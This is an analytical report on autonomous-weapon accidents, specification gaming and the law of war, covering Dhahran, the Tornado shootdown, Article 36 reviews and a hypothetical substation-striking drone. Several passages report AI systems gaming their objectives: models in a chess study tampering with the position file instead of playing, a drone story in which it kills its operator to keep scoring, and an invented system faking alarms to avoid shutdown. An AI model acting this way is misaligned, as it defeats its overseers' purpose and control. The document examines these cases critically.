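UNIDIR adds that in a complex system with many interconnected components, it may not be clear which one went wrong. Some disputed accidents may therefore have no clear explanation, even in unreleased records.

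### The Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded another 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire.

After a Patriot's radar detects an object, the system uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The system then processes only the part of the radar beam around that spot, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms that it is a Scud.

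The fault was in the timing. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers from the moment someone switched it on, and the software then converted the count into seconds. The computer could carry only 24 bits of precision, so each tenth of a second came out slightly short, by about 0.0000000954 seconds. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

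A timing error of a third of a second matters when the target is a ballistic missile, because the range gate moves about 2 metres for every thousandth of a second of error, according to GAO's figures.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

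After about 20 hours the Scud would fall outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100.

The Army had a warning on 11 February, when it received the Israeli data, which indicated that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. The system loses a Scud once the shift reaches 50 percent, so simple proportion gives a limit of 8 × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours. Army officials did not work out this limit because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long. They corrected the software, released the new version on 16 February, and on 21 February warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long was too long. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

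GAO, like the Army, attributed the failure to a software problem. Whether that problem was a malfunction depends on the detailed requirement for the timing code, which GAO does not quote. If it called for accurate tracking however long the system ran, the code departed from its design and the Patriot malfunctioned. If it was written only for short runs, the code met the requirement and the fault was in the specification. The second seems more likely, because the designers built the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours in each place. There was also human error, because a warning sent to Patriot users about long run times did not say how many hours were too long.

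The case does not resemble specification gaming. Missing a Scud met no objective the Patriot had been given, and the accident was a failure to fire, so there was no unlawful strike to explain. The case is still useful because outside auditors from GAO checked the explanation by analysing the relevant machine code themselves and repeating the key calculations behind the Army's correction. It also shows how a careless replay can mislead. If investigators had fed the Scud's radar track into a Patriot they had just switched on, its clock would have started at zero and this fault would not have appeared.

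### The gun that fired at decoys, 1991

On the same day, off Kuwait, the American frigate USS Jarrett hit the American battleship USS Missouri with rounds from its Phalanx, a fast-firing gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself when the crew puts it in automatic mode. Missouri had launched chaff, clouds of material that reflect radar and draw missiles away from a ship, and the Phalanx fired a quick burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship. One went through a thin metal wall and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

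The accounts disagree about when this happened. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* places it during an Iraqi attack with a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which a British destroyer shot down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it that afternoon, during a false alarm. In this version, another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited and warned that a missile was probably on its way. Missouri launched chaff, which came down between the two American ships, and the Phalanx locked on to it.

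The Defense Department found that "for some reason" the Phalanx "malfunctioned", but it named no part that broke. Chaff is supposed to look like a target on radar. If the gun measured the cloud correctly and the cloud met its target criteria, the Phalanx followed its design. The fault would then lie with criteria that did not cover the case of a friendly ship behind the target, or with the decision to leave the gun in automatic mode so close to one. If the cloud did not meet the criteria, "malfunctioned" is the right word.

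These possibilities would put the accident in three different categories. The official one is malfunction, but that is hard to be confident about without the gun's settings and a record of what its radar detected. The Navy called the damage superficial and nobody died, so there may have been little pressure to find out more.

### The Patriot and the Tornado, 2003

A US Patriot missile killed two British airmen on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were flying a Tornado back to their base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The battery sent a signal to check whether the object was friendly and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and chose to fire.

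The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), gives the immediate cause as a Patriot missile destroying the aircraft. One of the contributory factors it lists is close to specification gaming. The Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, using criteria based on the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met those criteria as it came down. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

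Several other failures make the case harder to classify. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the airmen probably had no warning of it. A reply from that equipment would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. Planners had routed returning aircraft without taking the Patriots' positions into account. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

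Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the summary to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The evidence supports this. The accident combined a malfunction in the victims' aircraft, an overly broad specification and a mistaken decision by people who were following their rules of engagement. There is no suggestion of misuse.

The accident also shows why changing the objective is a weak test by itself. Tighter criteria might well have saved the Tornado, but a working reply signal would have too, and so probably would a short delay before firing. Someone who tested only tighter criteria could blame the deaths on whoever wrote them, while someone who tested only a working reply signal could blame the people who maintained the aircraft.

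The summary says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from much of its usual support. The Patriot selected the target in the sense that its software put the wrong symbol on a screen, but people decided to launch, so it was not acting as an autonomous weapon when it killed the airmen.

### The South African gun, 2007

On 12 October 2007, eight anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, for a live-firing exercise against ground targets at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept shooting. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, along the line of guns, and fired a burst that killed nine soldiers and injured 15.

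Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a "computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. ITWeb reported that the defence force was looking into a possible software glitch. But the defence minister, Lekota (2007), said in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second and that the guns were set to manual. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in position. The computerised limits on where the gun can point apply only in electric mode.

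In January 2008, the board of inquiry found a mechanical failure, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that the technical investigators learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The investigators found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns. The board and the police both ruled out software and human negligence, according to *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008).

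This is the clearest malfunction of the four and the least relevant to autonomous weapons, because the gun was not selecting targets. Critics dispute the finding of no negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the available information suggested the gun's end-stops were not in place. These physical barriers keep a gun from turning beyond a safe arc, and he thought fitting them should be standard procedure. If he is right, a person's error allowed a broken pin to cause nine deaths. The unpublished report might settle whether the end-stops were in place.

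Scharre points out that identical weapons are likely to share the same software flaw, so many could fail in the same way at once. But identical metal parts can also share a weakness, as the ten sheared pins show, so similar failures in several autonomous weapons are not enough to blame the software.

### Has a fielded weapon ever gamed its specification?

No public record appears to confirm a case. The four accidents are not enough to establish one, because investigators have published too little of the necessary evidence.

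| Accident | Recording of the event | Target criteria or code | Replay with the same inputs | Test of a changed objective or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran | None from the battery | GAO analysed the timing code | None reported | GAO checked the Army's correction |
| USS Missouri | None published | None published | None reported | None reported |
| Tornado | The aircraft's recorder, unpublished | Described in general terms only | None reported | None reported |
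| South African gun | None published | Not relevant in manual mode | None reported | Not relevant in manual mode |

The Tornado case comes closest to specification gaming. The Patriot's criteria were a stand-in for "anti-radiation missile", as the sensor readings at Warsaw were for "in the air", and the Tornado met them. On a broad reading of specification gaming, that qualifies. But the same reading would cover every false alarm from a sensor that works as designed, and most engineers would just call those false alarms. The software matched a falling object to a loose description, and then people fired. It did not choose a surprising way of reaching a goal.

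The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that specification gaming has never happened in an autonomous weapon. An inquiry would miss it if it concluded only that the weapon "malfunctioned", or if it lacked the weapon's settings. A more reassuring explanation is probably true of most weapons now in service. A weapon that only compares sensor readings with a stored profile has few ways to satisfy its objective, and so few chances to satisfy it in a bad way.

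The best-known story of a weapon gaming its objective is fictional. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing and operations at the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator sometimes told it to leave a site alone, so the drone killed the operator to keep earning points. After its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The society's account of the talk described this as a simulated test, and news organisations around the world repeated it. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run it.

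The reasoning in Hamilton's story is sound but incomplete. If each site earns 10 points and the operator vetoes attacks on three of them, silencing the operator is worth up to 30 points. But the drone would also need to be able to attack its own side and to predict or learn that doing so would raise its score, and the story assumes both. A planner that can attack only missile sites could never choose to attack its own side, however bad its scoring.

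Other published scenarios have the same limitation. In one that Colijn and Podar invented, a surveillance system performs perfectly in tests, then raises false alarms in the field so that nobody will shut it down for underperformance. In another, a unit ordered to "defend at all costs" disregards a recall. Colijn and Podar can state the cause because they invented the scenarios. An investigator of a real case would first suspect a poor classifier if a system raised false alarms, and would check for a radio fault if a weapon ignored a recall.

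### What AI tests have found

Researchers who test AI systems are much better placed to confirm specification gaming, because they usually have the scoring code and a transcript of what the system did. They can also repeat a test many times, with the same instructions or different ones.

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told AI models to win at chess against a powerful chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Two models designed to reason at length, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, often tampered with the game instead of playing it. For example, a model could rewrite the file that stored the position of the pieces. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried tampering only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

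No part of the computer had to break for this to happen. The researchers plainly wanted the models to play chess, but a tampered game still counted as a win. The comparison between models also shows that the same objective can be harmless for one system and lead another to cheat. An objective that works for today's software may therefore be a bad one for its replacement.

Gaming also makes test results harder to interpret. Evaluators have to decide whether to count an attempt as a success if it satisfied the scorer but defeated the purpose of the task. If the chess researchers had counted only wins, a model that rewrote the position file could have looked like a very strong player. Counting the tampered games as losses would lower its results, and excluding them would mean judging it only on the games it played without tampering.

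How much of this applies to weapons depends on what the weapon can do. The AI models in the chess tests could run commands on a computer and reach the file that determined their success. A Phalanx has a radar, a gun and a set of criteria, and it can't rewrite the record of its results. Scharre describes the Harpy, a munition that circles for more than two and a half hours looking for radars and then dives into one. It can hit the wrong radar, or something it mistakes for a radar, but it can't invent a new plan. It would be wrong to use the rate of cheating in software tests as an estimate for weapons like these.

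The substation drone is a harder case. It can't edit its score either, but it can compare plans, and that was enough for it to rank the substation above the radars. If armed forces give such planners more options, the AI results become more relevant, because they show that capable software finds unwanted ways to satisfy an objective, even one written by specialists.

The problem of counting applies more directly to weapons tests. Suppose a ministry tests a trained drone in 100 simulated missions and the drone disables the radars in 90 of them, but in 40 of those 90 it does so by cutting power to a hospital. If the ministry counts these 40 missions as successes, the drone's success rate is 90 percent. If it counts them as failures, the rate is 50 percent, and if it discards them, 50 of the remaining 60 missions succeed, or about 83 percent. A buyer who sees only one of these figures needs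 to know how the testers counted the 40 hospital missions.

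## Does the cause of an unlawful strike matter under the law of war?

The cause of the substation strike, whether a malfunction or a badly written objective, matters under the law of war only if it changes the legal assessment of what somebody did. The law applies to people and states. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, the CCW GGE LAWS, provisionally agreed in December 2025 that it imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

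### The decision to launch

The duty to take precautions falls on the people who plan an attack or decide to carry it out. With the drone, those people made their last decision when they launched it. Lawyers judge that decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information, and they try to ignore anything learned afterwards.

A well-known precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg thought he might have misjudged the situation, but in 1948 it acquitted him of the charge over this destruction because he could honestly have concluded, from the facts as they appeared to him, that it was necessary.

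This standard does not protect people who choose not to find out. A commander who never asks what the drone can attack may honestly not know, but a reasonable commander would have asked.

### Accidental attacks on civilians

Suppose a fault that nobody could have found sends the drone into the hospital itself. Lawyers disagree about whether the strike breaks the rule of distinction.

Some read the rule as purely objective, so that an attacker who directs an attack at civilians breaks it whatever he believed. They point out that the treaty's list of grave breaches, its most serious violations, includes attacks on civilians only if they are wilful. The basic rule has no such condition, so they infer that it doesn't require intent.

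Others think that "directing" an attack at civilians involves some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake would rule out. Pacholska defends this view in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) but admits that the support for it is modest.

Pacholska's best precedent comes from the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies to have decided whether states violated the law of war. In 2005 it accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found that the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians or any other unlawful conduct. The precedent offers limited support because the commission considered only serious violations, and it might have required intent for those even if the ordinary rule does not. She also cites a 2017 British judgment on arms exports to Saudi Arabia that described distinction as a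 ban on intentional attacks, though the case was mainly about something else.

State practice is better evidence. Under the American and New Zealand military manuals, commanders are judged by their good faith or honest belief and by the information they had. Israel takes a similar position, and Pacholska found no clear contrary practice.

Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, offers another argument for the same view. States often pay the victims of honest mistakes without admitting legal responsibility, which suggests that they don't regard the mistakes as violations. Pacholska finds this unconvincing because the United States made the same kind of payment after its 2015 air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and many people consider that strike an obvious violation.

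The second view is stricter than it first appears. Milanovic counts a mistake as honest and reasonable only if the attacker has taken all feasible precautions, including steps to verify the target, so a sincere belief isn't enough if the attacker was careless.

Pacholska illustrates this with an invented case. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee towards a military base at night. The base's automated defence system identifies them as a threat, and the villagers don't respond to warnings. In one version, human sentries also take them for attackers and the commander approves the shooting. If the commander could not feasibly have checked further, Pacholska thinks that nobody has broken the law of war and that it makes no legal difference whether the wrong information came from the software or the sentries.

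In the other version, a fully autonomous system fires without any confirmation. Pacholska finds a breach here because the state has not done everything feasible to verify the target. The wrongful act is the commander's decision to use the system. In both versions, whether there is a breach depends on the care that people took, not on why the software misread the villagers.

Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan also wrote about mistaken strikes, in 2024. Neither they nor Milanovic discusses whether the standard for human mistakes should apply to AI systems, so applying it to the drone involves some guesswork.

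If honest and reasonable mistakes are not violations, the patients' families may have no legal claim against anyone. In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed making states strictly liable for serious violations, so that they would be responsible for the harm however careful they had been. States have not adopted the idea.

The dispute about distinction doesn't settle the substation case, though, because the substation was arguably a military objective. The problem there is proportionality, which is explicitly about the harm an attacker expects. A commander who reasonably expected no harm to the hospital has not broken the proportionality rule, even if the objective reading of distinction is correct.

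### Malfunction as an excuse

Armed forces often blame civilian deaths on a "technical error". Pacholska says that lawyers have traditionally not treated harm from such errors as a breach. She distinguishes mechanical malfunctions, which usually count as *force majeure* (an event that excuses a state from responsibility), from overlooked design failures, which can make a state responsible under its duty to review new weapons.

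*Force majeure* is a narrow excuse, though it seems to give a state a better defence if its weapon broke than if the weapon followed a bad design, a distinction like the one engineers draw. The UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility require an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that made it materially impossible to comply. A state can't use the excuse if its own conduct helped to cause the situation or if it had accepted the risk.

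The gap in the drone's score clearly fails this test, because the state's own officials and contractors wrote the score and nothing prevented them from including the patients. The memory fault is more likely to pass, since nobody chose it. But the state was responsible for maintaining the drone, and anyone who deploys armed electronics knows that some will fail. The excuse probably covers little more than faults that proper maintenance and checks would have missed.

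The war in Yemen shows how armed forces can overuse the excuse of technical error. The Saudi-led coalition's team for assessing reported incidents repeatedly blamed civilian losses on technical errors. UN experts complained in 2021 that these findings led to no apparent changes in the coalition's procedures, which they thought raised serious doubts about its commitment to the law. Pacholska describes the excuse as "already abused" and warns against automatically treating every malfunction of military AI as a technical error.

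### The first launch

With an autonomous weapon, it is not obvious who was in a position to expect the harm.

Suppose the drone is flying its first mission with its original score, which deducts nothing for indirect harm. The commander knows that the substation near the radars supplies a hospital. But according to the manual the drone attacks radars, it attacked nothing else in tests, and nobody mentioned power equipment at the briefing. He expects to use four munitions and destroy four radars. His mistake is honest and probably reasonable. If it is reasonable, he has not broken the rule of proportionality.

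In the memory-fault case, the commander could not have expected the drone to go near the substation if no feasible check would have caught the changed digit in its search area. So neither commander is at fault, even though only one of the drones followed its design.

The answer changes if the first commander learned in his briefing that the drone tries to silence radars with as few munitions as possible and can attack whatever powers them. He then had every fact he needed to predict the strike, since hitting the substation takes one munition instead of four. Under the ICRC's standard, the user must make sure every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, so he would have to ask about the substation. He could also have left it out of the search area. Skipping such an easy step breaches the duty to take precautions, even though nobody had ever seen the drone attack a substation.

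Specification gaming is therefore not worse in law than a malfunction just because the weapon worked as designed. But it is often easier to foresee, because someone could have read the design before the launch. Nobody could have learned from the same documents which digit a malfunction was about to change.

Often the people who could have spotted the problem were engineers, and the commander had to rely on what they told him. If they knew about it and didn't warn him, his mistake may still be reasonable. Even then, the state may be responsible, because its responsibility doesn't depend on any individual being guilty.

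### The second launch

Suppose an officer reports what happened and the report reaches other units. Nobody has changed the score, and a second commander is preparing to send the same model of drone against four radars powered by another substation, which also supplies a hospital.

The software will compare 39 with 36 again and choose the substation. The second commander should expect this, so he should also expect the hospital to lose power. If that harm is excessive, launching the drone breaks the rule of proportionality. Launching it also breaks the duty to take precautions if he could have excluded the substation from the search area or sent aircraft to attack the radars one by one. He can't call the strike an accident, even though his drone did exactly what the first one did.

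He doesn't need to know why the drone behaves this way. The same reasoning applies whether the cause was a coding error or something the drone learned in training, as long as the report gives him good reason to expect it to behave this way again.

The commander would learn much less from a report of a random memory fault. Suppose such faults send 1 drone in 1,000 to a place it should not attack. One incident doesn't make a second on his own mission any more likely. Over the next 200 missions, commanders should expect these faults to cause 0.2 wrongful strikes. If 20 of those missions take place near a substation that supplies a hospital, they should expect the gap in the score to cause 20. That is why a repeatable behaviour can't be excused as an accident after a single clear report, while a random fault can be excused for longer.

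The important question is whether the behaviour will recur, and knowing whether the weapon malfunctioned doesn't always answer it. The broken pin in the South African anti-aircraft gun was a malfunction, but once investigators had found the same damage in other guns, nobody could reasonably have been surprised by another broken pin. Conversely, a trained drone might attack power equipment without malfunctioning, but only under some rare combination of light and angle, so a single report would give commanders little idea of when to expect it.

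The case against the second commander could be complicated if he never received the report, or received only a vague version of it, like the Army's warning to Patriot users before Dhahran. If headquarters has the report and doesn't pass it on, the commander's mistake may be reasonable, but the headquarters staff will find it hard to argue that their own mistake was reasonable.

The other question is how much the later commander should have inferred from the report on the first strike. Suppose his mission involves no substation, but the drone destroys a pumping station that supplies both the radars' cooling system and a town's drinking water. He might reasonably have missed the connection if the report recorded only that a drone had attacked a substation, but he should have seen the danger if it explained that the score ignores all indirect harm. An accurate diagnosis of the first strike therefore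 increases how much later commanders should foresee under the law.

### When a fault has a known rate

Commanders accept some risk of random failure in every weapon, including ordinary shells that land in the wrong place. A commander who knows that 1 launch in 1,000 goes wrong may well be acting lawfully if he has taken the other precautions. But a ministry that plans 5,000 launches should expect about five wrongful strikes. The chance of at least one is

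1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or more than 99 percent. Nobody can predict which drone will fail, but officials can predict that some will. After they learn the rate and decide to keep using the drone, they will struggle to describe the next failure as unforeseen, and they have arguably accepted the risk, which would rule out *force majeure*.

That doesn't make every later launch unlawful. The law sets no maximum failure rate, and much depends on how easily someone could prevent the failure. If an operator can check the stored coordinates against the order in a minute, skipping that check is hard to justify even when faults are rare. If the only fix is to replace every memory chip in the fleet during a war, a commander has a better case for launching in the meantime, preferably at targets away from hospitals. The lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019) also argue that an attacker may accept more uncertainty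 when the target is more valuable. On that view, the same fault rate might be acceptable against a missile launcher that is about to fire but not against a parked lorry.

The law itself has a weakness here, because lawyers generally apply the rules of attack to one attack at a time, and the risk to civilians on each of the 5,000 missions is small. This makes it easier to fault a commander who launches a drone beside a hospital than officials who approve a programme knowing that about five of its strikes will go wrong.

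### The expert group's text

The expert group's December 2025 draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by" the law of war. This condition concerns a weapon's effects, so it could apply to a drone with faulty memory as well as to one with a badly written score.

The draft requires a commander to be able both to anticipate the weapon's effects and to limit them. Before the first launch, nobody anticipated that the drone would cut off the hospital. The second commander has the report, so he can anticipate it accurately. If anticipation were the only requirement, he would meet it more easily than the first commander. But he must also be able to keep the drone away from the substation. If he can do so but doesn't, the prohibition may not apply, since it covers effects that "cannot" be limited. He would instead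 be breaking the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions.

The condition presumably requires that the user be able to foresee the range of likely effects and keep them within legal bounds, for example by restricting the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The draft recommends limits of this kind elsewhere. The condition can't sensibly require a user to foresee every fault, because that would ban all autonomous weapons.

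Under the draft's paragraph on responsibility, states "should" provide understandable controls, instructions and training to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". The draft doesn't define that phrase. Under the American definition, it would cover the first substation strike whatever went wrong inside the drone, but not the version in which the commander wanted the hospital to lose power. All three measures are meant to help the weapon's users. They would have done little about the term missing from the score, although better training might have taught the commander to watch for it. Other paragraphs do apply to designers, calling for realistic testing and requiring designers to take the prohibitions into account.

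The word "malfunction" doesn't appear in the December draft. One advantage is that a state can't point to a special exemption for weapons that break. But the draft also leaves it to existing law whether a malfunction can excuse a strike.

By July 2026 a new draft required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. The December draft had contained neither of those words. The ICRC told the group that it was essential to keep the new paragraphs. The memory fault is most naturally treated as a failure of reliability. The gap in the score fits under predictability, at least until someone reports the gap and the drone's behaviour becomes predictable.

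States changed the text again before adopting it on 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft that its staff circulated the day before. Austria later complained that important paragraphs were missing and that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

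The prohibition on effects that cannot be anticipated and limited, which was in paragraph 32 of the July draft, probably survived in some form. In an automatic United Nations transcript from a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye lists paragraph 32 among those that used the word "must", which suggests that someone had reworded the prohibition. Türkiye added that it read these paragraphs as reflecting each state's existing obligations and creating no new ones. The group's chair later told the preparatory meeting that the agreed measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Neither he nor Türkiye mentioned unintended engagements or malfunction, so the December wording on those points may not be what states adopted.

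The text is not a treaty. The November review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and asked them to recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reported. Until states agree on something more, the commander at the substation has to follow existing law.

### The duty to investigate

Under the December draft, states "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations, and to take appropriate action. This is firmer than the paragraph on unintended engagements, which uses "should". The requirement also matters a great deal when a weapon could repeat the behaviour, because the lawfulness of a second launch depends heavily on what people learned from the first.

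A state can't know that a strike was a technical error until someone has investigated, so it can't refuse to investigate on the grounds that technical errors are not violations. An incident that looks like an innocent malfunction at first may turn out to be the result of the score the weapon was designed to maximize, and that score will produce the same strike again.

The draft's mechanisms are "internal", so a state could investigate its own weapon and publish nothing. The draft doesn't require anyone to preserve the drone's log, its settings or the version of the score it used. It also leaves "appropriate action" undefined, so a state could hold inquiries that change as little as the coalition's did in Yemen.

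A careless investigation can even help a state legally, at least for a while. If its investigators write "malfunction" and stop there, the next commander can honestly say that nobody warned him about substations. The excuse gets weaker with each similar strike, because at some point his superiors should have realised that the explanation was wrong. But civilians would be harmed in the meantime. To prevent that, investigators would need to work out how the drone scored its options and warn every unit with the same software before anyone launches another drone.

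## How do legal reviews of new weapons classify this behaviour?

A warning that comes only after a weapon has struck a hospital is too late for the patients there. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to look for such problems earlier, through a legal review of each new weapon. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

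More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out reviews, according to a 2019 article cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders know much more about the procedure than about the results.

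### The steps of a review

The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006) tells reviewers to check first whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as treaties do with chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If none does, they apply the general rules, such as those against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. If no rule applies, the guide says they should consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Buchan thinks these principles only help lawyers to interpret the other rules.

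The evidence for a legal review includes a technical description of the weapon, its actual performance, and its effects on health and the environment. A state that buys a weapon from abroad has to do its own review and can't simply accept the seller's opinion that the weapon is legal. To review the substation drone, the buyer would need to see the score, which a manufacturer may be reluctant to hand over.

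A reviewer can approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Conditions belong in the rules of engagement or operating procedures, where commanders will see them. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle armed with a machine gun. It accurately distinguishes soldiers from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in a storm. A reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works.

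The substation drone would probably pass this kind of review without conditions, and the reviewer might never open the file that contains the score. No treaty bans the drone, its munitions are ordinary, and a commander can direct it at a radar.

Damian Copeland, an Australian colonel, explains in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) that traditional reviews assess whether a weapon can be used lawfully. They don't normally cover distinction, proportionality or precautions, because those rules depend on the circumstances of each attack and commanders are responsible for applying them. This works well for a rifle, since a soldier chooses every target. With the drone, the commander has left part of that choice to a score, while the reviewer has assumed that the commander is making it.

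Copeland's remedy is an extra step he calls a functional review. Reviewers identify each targeting task the software performs and the legal rules that govern it. They decide what standard the software must meet, then test it in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. Australia's armed forces added this step to their guide and planned in March 2024 to try it over the following 12 to 24 months.

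This would give someone a reason to read the score, but the tests would reveal the problem only if one of them included a substation that also supplied civilians. If every test site had its own generators, the drone would pass again. Reading the score may work better than testing here, because it has only three terms. A lawyer who checked the formula for each harm that the law counts would soon notice that indirect harm was missing. There is no such formula for a trained weapon's learned behaviour, so reviewers depend much more on tests. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out in 2015 that testing autonomous weapons properly takes a lot of money and technical skill, which gives states a reason to share the work.

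### Misuse, unreliability or expected use

According to the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, which Lawand quotes, a state need only assess a weapon's "normal or expected use". It need not foresee "all possible misuses", because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully.

The commander in the first substation strike did not misuse the drone, because he sent it against enemy radars, following the manual, and had no unlawful purpose. The commander who launched it to cut the hospital's power did misuse it, and the reviewer had no duty to foresee his plan. But his malice would not excuse a reviewer who failed to notice the behaviour he exploited, since the drone behaves the same way whoever launches it.

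A review could also treat the strike as a reliability problem and express it as a percentage. Suppose testers fly two drones on 500 missions each, and each drone makes 10 wrongful strikes. Both are 98 percent reliable. The first has a memory fault that appears at random. The second has the original score, and its wrongful strikes happened in the only 10 missions where the radars drew power from a substation that also supplied a hospital. If an armed force flies each drone on 100 missions, 60 of them against radars that share a substation with a hospital, it should expect about 2 wrongful strikes from the first drone and 60 from the second.

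The second drone's 98 percent figure mostly reflected where the testers had flown it. More missions at the same kinds of site would have made the figure more precise but just as misleading. Reviewers therefore need to ask both how reliable a weapon is and how predictable its effects are, which the ICRC also treats as separate questions.

Expected use refers to how people are expected to use a weapon, rather than what the weapon does while they use it. The ministry expected commanders to send the drone against groups of radars. If some of those radars run on the public electricity supply, sending the drone against them is still part of its expected use, and hitting the substation is an effect of that use, even if the ministry never expected it. Lawand also tells reviewers to consider a weapon's characteristics and foreseeable effects, so a reviewer can't consider only its stated purpose.

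The ministry's better objection is that nobody can list every plan that software might produce. If reviewers don't have to foresee every misuse, perhaps they shouldn't have to foresee every strange plan either. But the reason for exempting misuse doesn't carry over well, because misuse depends on a later decision by a person, who can avoid it by obeying the law. The first commander was trying to obey the law, but he couldn't avoid an effect that nobody had told him about, and the review was one of the few chances to find it.

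Specification gaming counts as expected use when it happens on the kind of mission the weapon is meant for. But the reviewer isn't responsible for every surprise. A trained drone may do something only in rare conditions, and if a thorough review misses it, the effect was not reasonably foreseeable.

### The rockets fired at Zagreb

In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, of crimes that included ordering rocket attacks on Zagreb on 2 and 3 May 1995. The rockets, M-87 Orkans, were unguided and carried warheads that scattered small bombs, so they were dangerous to civilians even when they worked normally.

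The tribunal heard that an Orkan fired from its maximum range of 50 kilometres can miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction, so it could land anywhere in a circle of about 3 square kilometres. The crews had fired from close to that range. The judges treated this dispersion as a characteristic of the weapon and did not need to find that any rocket had malfunctioned. They concluded that, because of the dispersion, an Orkan fired from that distance was incapable of hitting specific targets. They also noted that news coverage of the first day's attack had made its effects known before the second day's attack.

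The drone's tendency to target substations is similar to the Orkan's error. It occurs even when the drone works perfectly, and how dangerous it is depends on where people use the drone. An Orkan is more accurate at shorter ranges, and firing one at tanks in open country would endanger far fewer civilians than firing one at a city. The drone is likewise much less dangerous at a radar site that has its own generators. A reviewer who knew these facts could set conditions on the use of either weapon.

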